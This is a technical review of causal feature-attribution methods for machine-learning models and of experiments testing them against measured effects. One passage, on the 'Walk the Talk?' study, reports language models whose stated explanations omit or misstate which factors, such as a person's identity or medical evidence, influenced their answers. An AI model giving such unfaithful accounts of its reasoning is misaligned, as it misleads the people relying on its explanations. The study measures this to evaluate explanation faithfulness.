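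The restriction moves credit from effects to their causes. For example, the model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone might add 100 rentals for each degree. The average temperature is again 10 degrees over the year, 15 in autumn and 4 in winter. The table shows how much of the 300 extra rentals on a 13-degree day is credited to season and how much to temperature.

| Shapley values | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature | Winter: season | Winter: temperature |
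|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +300 | 0 | +300 |
| Causal | +250 | +50 | −300 | +600 |
| Asymmetric causal | +500 | −200 | −600 | +900 |

The asymmetric values for season equal its total effect, which is 500 more rentals than average for an autumn day and 600 fewer for a winter day. This equality holds for any feature that joins first in every permitted order and shares no hidden cause with the other features. The attribution of such a feature is E[f|do(A=a)] − E[f], so the attribution has both the zero property and the sign property for the total effect.

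Features that join later have no such guarantee. Compared with the yearly average, 13 degrees raises the prediction by 300, yet temperature's attribution in autumn is −200. That value is correct as a comparison with a normal autumn day, but a reader who assumes the same baseline for both features would conclude that the warmth of the day reduced rentals.

Heskes and colleagues raise a different objection, using the two-coin model, in which each coin has a Shapley value of 0.25 when the output is 1. If A is now assumed to precede B, with an arrow of zero strength from A to B, the distribution of the coins stays the same, but the asymmetric values change to 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Both coins have an ACE of zero, so the asymmetric value agrees with the ACE for A but not for B. Symmetric causal values do not change abruptly in this way, and they approach the marginal values as the strength of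 the arrow approaches zero.

It is an open question which version people find more natural. Heskes and colleagues cite a theory that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which suits the average over all orders. Under another theory, people mostly credit the root cause in a chain of events over time, which suits the asymmetric version.

### do-Shapley values for real outcomes

Causal Shapley values require a model that one can run on any input. Jung and colleagues apply the same formula to real-world outcomes and call the results do-Shapley values. In their example, a video streaming company wants to know how sales calls, discounts, reported bugs and other factors contribute to keeping customers. The company can't observe the same customers again under different conditions, so it has to estimate E[Y|do(X_S = x_S)] from past data.

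The four axioms uniquely determine the do-Shapley values, but hidden common causes can make these values impossible to estimate from observational data. Suppose a graph has an arrow from ice cream sales to drownings, and unrecorded hot weather influences both. It is then impossible to tell from the data how much of their association comes from the effect of sales on drownings. Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values can be calculated from observational data if no chain of hidden common causes links a variable to one of its direct effects. The ice cream graph fails this condition. If an expert could rule out the arrow, the condition would hold and ice cream sales would get a value of zero.

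Without this result, one would have to check every coalition separately, and their number doubles with each added feature. The time to check the condition grows only with the cube of the number of variables.

If there are no hidden common causes, E[Y|do(X_S = x_S)] is the average of the expected outcome when the features in S are fixed at x_S and every other feature keeps its usual distribution given the features before it in the causal order. If the features also do not influence one another, this reduces to back-door adjustment.

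Jung and colleagues provide three ways to estimate the formula from a sample:

- Weighting uses only the cases that happen to have the set values, and gives more weight to cases in which those values were unlikely.
- Regression predicts the outcome from the features and averages the predictions, working back through the causal order.
- Double machine learning combines the two, so that its error depends on the product of their errors.

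The product makes the third estimator more robust, because the estimator still converges to the right value if, at each step, either the probabilities or the regression is correct. If both have small errors, their product is smaller still. To limit the number of coalitions, the algorithm draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's contributions over them.

The features have to be discrete, and the data quickly become too sparse for weighting as the number of features grows. Ten binary features have 1,024 combinations of values, so a sample of 1,000 averages less than one case per combination.

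When Y is a real outcome, do-Shapley values add up to E[Y|do(X = x)] − E[Y], the effect of setting all features, rather than to the difference between a prediction and its baseline. If ice cream sales are the only feature and hot weather explains their whole association with drownings, high sales predict more drownings than average but have a do-Shapley value of zero. The total is also zero because setting sales would not change drownings, so the values are still additive. When Y is a model's output, setting all inputs produces the prediction itself, so the values add up to the difference between the prediction and its baseline.

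### Computing them exactly

With d features, a Shapley value involves 2ᵈ coalitions. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) evaluate fewer of them by using the fact that many interventions have the same result. If A affects the outcome only through B, then setting both A and B has the same effect as setting B alone, so the coalitions {B} and {A, B} have the same value, which only needs to be calculated once.

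For any coalition, let its basis be the members that can still reach the outcome without passing through another member. Its closure adds every feature whose paths to the outcome all pass through the coalition. All coalitions between the basis and the closure have the same value and form one class. The algorithm finds the classes as follows:

1. Start with the set of all features, which is its own closure.
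2. Find its basis by removing the arrows into the set's members and checking which members still have a path to the outcome.
3. Remove each member of the basis in turn. Each of the smaller sets is again its own closure.
4. Repeat this for the smaller sets until none are left, and calculate v once for each set found.
5. Multiply each value by a weight that adds up the Shapley weights of all coalitions in its class.

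In the example where A causes B and B alone determines the outcome, the algorithm finds {A, B}, then {A}, then the empty set, so it calculates three values instead of four. For a chain of 20 features, it calculates 21 values instead of 1,048,576. The running time is proportional to r·(d + e + T), where r is the number of classes, e is the number of arrows and T is the time to calculate v once.

The number of classes, r, depends on the graph. It is smallest for a chain and reaches 2ᵈ if each of the d features has its own arrow to the outcome. In the causal graphs that Witter and colleagues learned from real datasets, r typically lay between these extremes.

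This limits the benefit for explaining trained models. If Y is the model's output and the model uses all of its inputs, every input has its own arrow to Y, so no feature can block another and each coalition is its own class. A model with 25 inputs still requires more than 33 million values. The algorithm saves the most computation when Y is a real outcome with only a few direct causes.

For cases with too many classes to calculate a value for each, Witter and colleagues offer an estimator that uses a fixed number of calculations. It selects coalitions from different classes, so it never calculates the same value twice, and it becomes exact once the number of calculations reaches r. They report errors several orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier estimators as the number of calculations approaches r.

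They also make it easier to check whether the data suffice. According to their proof, every coalition's value can be calculated from observational data if and only if the effect of setting each single feature can. With 20 features, a user only has to check 20 interventions before starting, instead of finding out partway through that the value of one of about a million coalitions can't be calculated from the data.

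### Weights, arrows and paths

*Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the causal graph from the data instead of requiring the user to supply it. It then weights each feature's attribution by the absolute value of the feature's estimated total effect, so a feature with an estimated effect of zero gets an attribution of zero. For the model that outputs B, this would remove the unjustified 0.2 that A receives from conditional Shapley values when B causes A.

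Because the weight is an absolute value, however, it cannot correct the sign of an attribution. When B causes A and the model outputs B − 0.2A, the total effect of A is −0.2, but its conditional Shapley value is +0.14 when both features are 1. Multiplying that value by the absolute effect, 0.2, makes it smaller but leaves it positive. Using the signed effect as the weight would not help, because multiplying a correct negative attribution by a negative effect would make it positive.

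The accuracy of the weights also depends on the accuracy of the learned graph. Several graphs can fit the same data, so the algorithm needs additional assumptions or variables to choose among them.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* proposes DAG-SHAP, which intervenes on the arrows of the graph instead of on whole features. Intervening on an arrow changes the feature's value for one recipient and leaves the old value for the others. In the earlier case, A causes B, the model outputs B − 0.6A, and both features are 1. Changing A from its average of 0.5 to 1 only along its arrow to the output lowers the output by 0.3. Changing it only along its arrow to B raises the expected value of B, and therefore the output, by 0.4. Intervening on A as a whole would combine these two effects.

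Even after separating the arrows, a method must still divide the credit for a path that runs through several features. The total effect of A here is +0.1. If A gets half of the path's 0.4, its attribution is −0.1. The sign is right only if A gets more than three quarters. A method that explains the prediction completely cannot give both features full credit for the path, because any credit it gives A comes out of B's share.

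*Causal Integrated Gradients* makes a similar change to integrated gradients by routing the path from the baseline to the input along the causal graph. On the usual straight path, all features change at once, and each gets credit only for the model's slope with respect to that feature. With the same model, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the straight path gives A −0.6 and B +1.

A path along the graph can move A first and let B respond. B rises by 0.8 for each unit of A, so the output changes by 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, which is attributed to A. B then moves the remaining distance from 0.8 to 1 and gets the other 0.2. The attributions add up to 0.4, the difference between the two outputs, and A's attribution now equals its total effect. As in asymmetric Shapley values, features further along the graph get only the change not already attributed to their causes. Such a path requires a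 differentiable model and an estimate of how strongly each feature responds to its causes.

### Why effects do not add up to the prediction

Unlike complete attributions, average effects need not add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, because features can interact and one feature can affect the prediction through another. In the table, A and B are each 1 in half of all cases, and both are 1 in the case being explained.

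| Model | Prediction minus average | Effect of A | Effect of B | Sum of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B, independent features | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A·B, independent features | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B, where A causes B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With A·B, half of each feature's effect depends on the other feature also being 1, so neither average effect includes the gain from having both. Shapley values divide this missing gain of 0.25 equally, which gives each feature 0.375. When A causes B, both effects include the change that A produces through B.

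Attributions can equal the direct effects and be complete in every case if and only if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of one function per feature. If the prediction always equals the average plus the sum of the features' direct effects, the model must be additive, because each effect depends only on the value of its own feature. Conversely, in any additive model, the direct effect of a feature is its own function minus that function's average, and these differences add up to the prediction minus the average.

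Even in an additive model, total effects may not add up to the required amount. Their sum exceeds it by the sum of all indirect effects, which is 0.4 in the last row, so the two match only if there are no indirect effects or if the indirect effects cancel out.

Rescaling the effects does not solve the problem. In the earlier model A·B, A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and B is usually 1 but −4 in the case at hand. When A=1, the effect of A is +0.5, the effect of B is zero, and the prediction is 4 below average. Making the effects add up to −4 would require multiplying them by −8, which would give A the wrong sign. For the two coins, both effects are zero, so no factor can make them add up to 0.5.

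A method must therefore give up either completeness or equality with average effects. Completeness helps someone who wants a full account of one prediction, such as an applicant who asks where the 20 extra points of risk came from. However, it credits single features with what only their combination achieved. Someone who plans to change a feature needs to know the effect, and for that purpose Chattopadhyay and colleagues are right to regard completeness as irrelevant. A method could serve both users by reporting the average effects and giving the remainder as a separate number. For A·B, it would report 0.25 for each feature and 0.25 for the combination. When A causes B, it would report 0.4, 0.5 and a correction of −0.4 for the overlap.

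The table below compares the methods, assuming the causal information they are given is correct. "No effect in any context" refers to the weaker version of the zero property.

| Method | Zero property | Sign property | Adds up to the prediction | Required knowledge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE as attribution (Chattopadhyay and colleagues) | Yes, for the direct effect, if exact | Yes, for the direct effect, if exact | No | Inputs do not influence one another | Second derivatives for each setting |
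| ACE with connected inputs (Reddy and colleagues) | Yes, for either effect, if exact | Yes, for either effect, if exact | No | Graph of the features, no hidden common causes | Training a new network |
| Causal Shapley values | For features with no effect in any context | Not guaranteed | Yes | Causal order of groups, reason for correlations within each | Sampling missing features for many coalitions |
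| Asymmetric causal Shapley values | Total effect, for features that always join first | Total effect, for features that always join first | Yes | Same as for causal Shapley values | Same, with fewer orders |
| do-Shapley values | For features with no effect in any context | Not guaranteed | Only if Y is the model's output | Causal graph, including where hidden common causes lie | One estimate per coalition, or per class with the exact algorithm |
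| Causal SHAP | Total effect, if the estimate is exactly zero | No correction of wrong signs | Not after weighting, unless rescaled | Assumptions that allow learning the graph | Learning the graph and estimating effects |
| DAG-SHAP | Depends on how paths share credit | Depends on how paths share credit | Yes, as a Shapley value | Causal graph | Many combinations of arrows |
| Causal Integrated Gradients | Depends on the route | Depends on the route | Yes, if the path ends at the input | Causal graph, strength of each arrow, differentiable model | Gradients along the path |

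## Experiments that compare attributions with measured effects

Proofs about attribution methods assume conditions such as a correct graph and exact calculation, so testing how well attributions agree with effects in practice requires measuring the effects separately and comparing the two. Few researchers have made this comparison. *Causal Integrated Gradients*, by Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, reports no earlier study that directly compared attributions for single cases with conditional average effects.

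### Simulated data with known effects

Michiels and colleagues generated random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features, with five runs for each size. Features with no causes in the graph were random noise. Every other feature depended on its causes through a weighted sum, a curved function of such a sum, or an interaction. The outcome was a weighted sum of a random fifth of the features. They trained a lasso regression, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero, to predict the outcome.

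Because they had written the equations themselves, they could calculate each feature's effect on the model's output without estimating it from data. Their reference for feature i is a conditional average effect:

CATEᵢ = E[f | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ), roots] − E[f | do(Xᵢ = bᵢ), roots]

Here bᵢ is the baseline value, and "roots" means that the other root features keep their values from the case. For 100 cases per run, they calculated the rank correlation between attributions and effects.

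On root features, causal integrated gradients correlated almost perfectly with the measured effects, and causal Shapley values did nearly as well. Ordinary integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values did considerably worse. Causal integrated gradients also had the highest correlation across all features. The results hardly changed when the method was given only the correct graph and had to learn from data how features influence one another.

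The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks because, for a linear model, a path that moves the root features first gives each of them its total effect. On those features, the test therefore mainly confirms that the method computes what it was designed to compute. Sampling error may also partly explain why causal Shapley values did worse, since they were computed from only ten random feature orders, and from only four in graphs with 464 or more features.

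Features further down the graph are a harder test. Michiels and colleagues give an example in which A fully determines B and both contribute equally to the output. Suppose B always equals A, the output is A + B, both features average 0, and both are 1 in the case being explained.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing the feature from 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 2 | 0 |
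| Causal Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1 | 1 |

They call the zero for B correct because B contributes nothing independent of A. But by their own reference, B has an effect of 1, since setting B to 0 while A stays at 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The benchmark would not penalise this zero, because causal integrated gradients and causal Shapley values both rank A above B, as the effects do, and so both get a rank correlation of 1.

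A rank correlation can't detect violations of the zero property or the sign property. Suppose three features have effects of −2, 0 and +3 and attributions of 1, 2 and 9. The order is the same, so the correlation is perfect, but the feature with no effect gets an attribution of 2 and the feature with a negative effect gets a positive attribution. The simulation could easily have included a stricter test by counting the non-zero attributions among features that the lasso ignores and that influence no feature it uses, since these features have an effect of exactly zero.

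### When the reference is another attribution

A benchmark is not causal just because it uses a known causal model. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* tests its method, DAG-SHAP, on simulated data with two independent causes, X₁ and X₂, each uniform between 0 and 10. Two other features, X₃ and X₄, each equal X₁ + X₂ plus noise with the same uniform distribution. The outcome is X₁·X₃ + X₂·X₄.

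To obtain reference values, the researchers split X₁ and X₂ into copies, one for each outgoing arrow. They then computed asymmetric causal Shapley values on the split graph and added up the values of the copies. For a neural network, the mean absolute difference from these reference values was 6.8 for DAG-SHAP, 19.8 for marginal Shapley values, 31.0 for conditional ones and 58.8 for causal ones.

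DAG-SHAP also gives each arrow its own credit, so the reference and the method share their main assumption. The low error shows that two ways of calculating similar attributions agree. The effect of X₁ would have been easy to calculate, because the expected outcome under do(X₁=a) is a² + 15a plus a constant. Raising X₁ from 0 to 10 therefore raises the expected outcome by 250.

### LIME and SHAP against known causes

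In *Looking at Explainable AI Methods Through The Lens of Causality*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Ashrafi Asli (2023) compared attributions from two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, with the known causes in more than 500 simulated datasets. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs of a complex one for inputs near the case being explained, and uses the simple model's weights as attributions.

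Each dataset had 10,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome that depended on whether a weighted sum of its causes was at least zero. Ashrafi Asli trained neural networks with one, two and five hidden layers, whose average accuracies were 94%, 97% and 98%. He averaged the absolute attributions over the cases and compared each feature's share of the total with its share of the causal weights. The total error in these shares can range from 0 to 2. Kendall's tau measures agreement in order, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

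In the table, the "treatment" is one cause he singled out in each dataset. The figures are for the network with two hidden layers.

| Causal structure | Error, LIME | Error, SHAP | Order, LIME | Order, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes independent | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Other causes also influence the treatment, which is the strongest cause | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Same, but all causes are about equally strong | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
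| Same, but the treatment is the weakest cause | 0.81 | 0.93 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Some features are consequences of the outcome | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The treatment acts only through other features | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The larger networks did not produce better results. Ashrafi Asli concludes that users can't trust such explanations to show what causes the outcome unless they know that the features cause it independently.

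That conclusion is right for the real outcome, but the errors aren't necessarily faults of LIME or SHAP. In one dataset, the features included consequences of the outcome, and SHAP gave two of them 92% of the credit and the only true cause less than 1%. As in the infection example, such consequences are good evidence of the outcome, so the attributions may describe the network correctly. In the last row, the treatment has no direct effect, and SHAP's low value for it is correct if attributions should follow direct effects on the model's output.

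The reference values also mix direct and total effects. The thesis counts only the direct weights of other causes when they influence the treatment, but it counts the treatment's total effect when the treatment acts through other features. A single method could match both only by accident.

Differences in spread may explain some of the excess credit for the treatment. In a linear model, a feature's average absolute SHAP value is its weight times its average distance from the mean. If the treatment varies three times as much as another cause with the same weight, SHAP gives it three times the credit, while the reference gives both the same share. The printed formulas also make the treatment an exact weighted sum of the causes that influence it. If the formulas are complete, the treatment adds no information beyond those causes, so the data do not determine whether a network uses the treatment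 or the causes.

The thesis comes closer to testing the zero property than the benchmark of Michiels and colleagues, because it includes features unrelated to everything else and reports their attributions. When all causes were independent, these features got very small shares and ranked below the true causes. But in a dataset where three causes also influenced the treatment, SHAP gave the unrelated features between 4% and 5% each, and only 4% to a cause whose true share was 13%. An average of absolute values is zero only if every attribution is zero, so a strict test would need a tolerance. Absolute values also remove the signs, so this experiment provides no evidence about the sign property.

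### Finding the genes that drive a response

Biologists usually want to find causes rather than estimate the size of their effects. Michiels and colleagues simulated a network of roughly 2,400 genes and trained a neural network to use these genes to predict how far a cell had developed. Causal integrated gradients ranked the regulator genes that drive development higher than any standard method did, including DeepSHAP and ordinary integrated gradients.

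Causal integrated gradients received the true regulatory graph, while most of its competitors received no information about how the genes depend on each other. The regulators are upstream in that graph, so any method that shifts credit upstream has an advantage. Michiels and colleagues reply that their attributions vary with a cell's stage of development, which the graph alone could not produce. This is good evidence that the method also uses the data, but the test still covers only the ranking.

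Their second test used 24,562 real blood cells, some of which had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. A network used 6,941 genes to predict whether a cell had received the protein. No true causal graph was available, so the researchers built a graph from a database of known gene interactions. They then checked whether each attribution method gave high ranks to the regulators that responded to interferon in a separate analysis of the data. Causal integrated gradients did best on this measure.

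Another measure gave the opposite result. It took the ten genes whose attributions differed most between treated and untreated cells, and counted how many had clearly changed in activity after treatment. The share was 94–100% for DeepSHAP and integrated gradients, but only 34–52% for causal integrated gradients, depending on the cell type. Michiels and colleagues explain that their method favours the regulators behind the response, whose own activity often changes little.

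In the interferon experiment, the experimenters intervened on the outcome that the network predicts, not on its inputs. The treatment changed gene activity, but no gene affected which cells the experimenters treated. If Y is the real outcome, the zero property requires an attribution of zero for all 6,941 genes. Neither ranking test can therefore show whether the attributions agree with the effects of genes on the outcome.

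### Changing features inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, by Xie and Al-Moubayed, measures effects by intervening in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The features are entries in a long list of numbers, rather than input words. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, produces this list from the language model's internal state, and most of the numbers are zero for any given text. Researchers use such features because many seem to correspond to a recognisable idea.

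The experiment had four steps:

1. Run sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 and record the 32,768 features in its seventh layer at the end of each sentence.
2. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether the review is positive. One probe was a logistic regression and the other a small neural network.
3. Attribute the probe's output to the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler method, gradient × input, which multiplies the slope at the case by the distance from the baseline.
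4. Change one feature inside GPT-2 and measure how its score for "wonderful" as the next word changes relative to its score for "awful".

For the main test, Xie and Al-Moubayed kept the 116 features that the logistic regression used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. They averaged the attributions over 2,000 sentences, though an appendix mentions 1,000 sentences for the main interventions. They intervened by steering, which meant adding a fixed amount to one feature.

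The experiments tested size and direction separately. The size test used the rank correlation between attributions and effects with their signs removed, and the direction test kept the signs. If the effects are +3, −2 and +1 and the attributions are −3, +2 and −1, the correlation is 1 without the signs and −1 with them.

| Probe and method | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input | 0.26* | −0.05 |
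| Logistic regression: its own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network: integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network: gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP values correlated weakly with the size of the effects. With 116 features, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.44. In ten smaller samples of 20 features each, none of the 150 tests remained significant after correction.

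SHAP did not track direction at all in this test, which the design made almost inevitable. For the logistic regression, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average over the 2,000 sentences and its average over the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the two averages differ only by chance. If a feature averages 0.50 in the large sample and 0.48 in the small one, its attribution has the same sign as its weight. If it averaged 0.52 in the small sample, the attribution would have the opposite sign, even though the model is the same.

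Signed Shapley values measure differences from the average, and these differences cancel over a whole population. Steering always pushes a feature upwards, so its effect should follow the slope. This probably explains why the plain weights, which are slopes, predicted direction much better. The global test shows that averaged signed SHAP values are unsuited to predicting the direction of steering, but it is weak evidence about whether SHAP gives the right sign in a single case.

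### One sentence at a time

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested attributions for single sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest SHAP values for that sentence and the 20 with the largest average values. They set each feature to zero inside GPT-2 and compared the change in its output with both kinds of attribution. The table gives average rank correlations.

| | Logistic regression: local | Logistic regression: global | Neural network: local | Neural network: global |
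|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, all chosen features | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Size, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction, all chosen features | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

In the first row, local attributions seem far better at predicting size because the comparison includes inactive features. Many features with large average values are inactive in any one sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so local attributions score better by identifying which features are active. Among active features, local attributions are no better than global ones at predicting size for the logistic regression, and global attributions do better for the neural network.

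Local attributions still match the direction of effects better when only active features are counted, and they did better in about nine sentences out of ten. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. This conclusion may be too strong, because the signs of the averages are due to chance and the same global values are used for all 100 sentences. A sign that is wrong by chance can therefore count against the global values many times. The local correlations are also low, at 0.09 to 0.14, and most of the gap between local and global correlations comes from the global ones being negative.

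The baselines also differ. The intervention compares a feature's value with zero, while SHAP compares it with the feature's average. When a feature is inactive, the intervention has no effect, but the SHAP value is non-zero if the probe uses the feature and the feature's average is above zero. Even an exact SHAP value would then seem to violate the zero property.

### Why agreement between methods proves little

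For the neural network probe, the attribution methods correlated more strongly with one another than with the measured effects. The rank correlation of absolute values was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient × input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient × input. None of the three had a correlation above 0.28 with the size of the effects.

The three methods can agree and still be wrong, because they explain the same probe and draw their baselines from the same 100 sentences. An unusual baseline sample therefore affects all three. For the logistic regression, the methods are the same formula, so they agree perfectly, but their correlation with direction is −0.05.

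The attributions explain the probe's output, but the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's choice between two words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test whether the features matter to the language model itself. A probe can use a feature that carries information about sentiment even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word. A poor match between attributions and effects may therefore come from the attribution method, the probe or the intervention. Comparing the attributions with changes in the probe's own output would isolate the attribution method's contribution.

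The study covers one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. The probes were only 76% and 74% accurate, so even a perfect explanation of them would not fully account for sentiment in the reviews.

### Inserted and deleted words

When attributions and effects disagree, the measurement may be too insensitive. To check this, Xie and Al-Moubayed made pairs of sentences whose difference in sentiment they knew in advance. For some pairs, they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. For others, they appended "it was" and a sentiment word to a neutral sentence. The probability GPT-2 gave "wonderful" relative to "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions.

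They then used the attributions to try to identify the features that the edit had changed. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the rank correlation between the attributions and the effect of removing each feature from the edited sentence.

| Edit and attribution | AUROC | Correlation with effect |
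|---|---|---|
| Insertion: local SHAP | 0.792 | 0.54 |
| Insertion: global SHAP | 0.792 | 0.46 |
| Insertion: probe weights | 0.610 | 0.17 |
| Deletion: local SHAP | 0.520 | 0.25 |
| Deletion: global SHAP | 0.509 | 0.16 |
| Deletion: probe weights | 0.503 | −0.10 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its influence over many features, each of which changes too little to notice. They conclude that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence.

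The position of the words could also explain the difference. The study records features at the end of the sentence, which is where inserted sentiment words always are, while deleted ones could have been anywhere in the sentence. The insertions also add a whole clause, which may change features unrelated to sentiment. Inserting and deleting the same word in the same position would distinguish between these explanations.

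The AUROC measures how well the attributions separate features that the edit changed from features that it left unchanged. A test of the zero property would instead separate features that affect the output from those that don't. The correlations in the last column are more relevant to this comparison, and they are also higher for insertions.

### The effects of concepts in a text

A reader who asks why a model rated a restaurant review as negative usually wants to hear about the food or the service, not about single words or internal features. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines the effect of such a concept as the ACE of its presence on the model's output. Intervening on a concept in text is harder than setting a column in a table to zero, because someone has to write the review that would have existed with, for example, bad service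 instead of good and everything else the same.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) made this possible for restaurant reviews with the *CEBaB* dataset. People rewrote short reviews to change the description of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise). The difference between a model's outputs on the original and rewritten versions is the measured effect for that review, which researchers can compare with an explanation method's estimate. The benchmark scores size and direction both separately and together, a distinction the GPT-2 study later made too. A writer who changes the service may also change the tone, in which case the measured effect reflects both changes.

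*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the explanations that language models give in words. A second language model changes one concept in a question, such as a person's gender, and a statistical model estimates how much the change influences the answers. The researchers compare this estimate with how often the explanations name the concept as an influence. On questions about social bias, some explanations left out the influence of a person's identity, and on medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

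An explanation that omits an influential concept corresponds to a false zero, and one that cites a concept with no influence corresponds to a violation of the zero property. The comparison concerns the strength of influence, so it does not test the sign property.

### What each design tests

| Study | Reference | Zero property | Sign property | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated graphs (*Causal Integrated Gradients*) | Calculated effect on the model's output | No, although exact zeros were available | Only through signed ranks | Yes |
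| Simulated causes (Ashrafi Asli) | Causal weights for the real outcome | Partly, through unrelated features | No | Yes |
| GPT-2, steering and removal (Xie and Al-Moubayed) | Measured effect on the choice between two words | No | Only through signed ranks | Yes |
| GPT-2, edited sentences (Xie and Al-Moubayed) | Features changed by the edit, and effects of removing them | Partly, as a ranking task | No | Yes |
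| Rewritten reviews (*CEBaB*) | Measured effect on the model's output | Not as a separate test | Partly, through its score for direction | No |
| Changed questions (*Walk the Talk?*) | Estimated influence on the answers | Partly, through concepts without influence | No | No |

Rank correlation is a weak test of the sign property, even when the ranks include the signs. If three effects are 1, 2 and 3 and their attributions are −3, −2 and −1, the rank correlation is 1 although every sign is wrong.

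To test attributions directly, researchers would first choose the smallest effect that matters. Among features whose effects are certainly smaller, they would count the attributions that fall outside the tolerance around zero. Among features whose effects are certainly larger, they would count the attributions with the wrong sign. Both counts would use the same outcome and baseline. In the earlier example, the effects were −2, 0 and +3, and the attributions were 1, 2 and 9. Despite their perfect rank correlation with the effects, these attributions would fail the one zero test, because the feature with no effect gets 2, and one of the two sign tests, because the feature with an effect of −2 gets 1.

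Such a test should also count the features with an effect that get zero. Otherwise, a method that gave every feature zero would pass.
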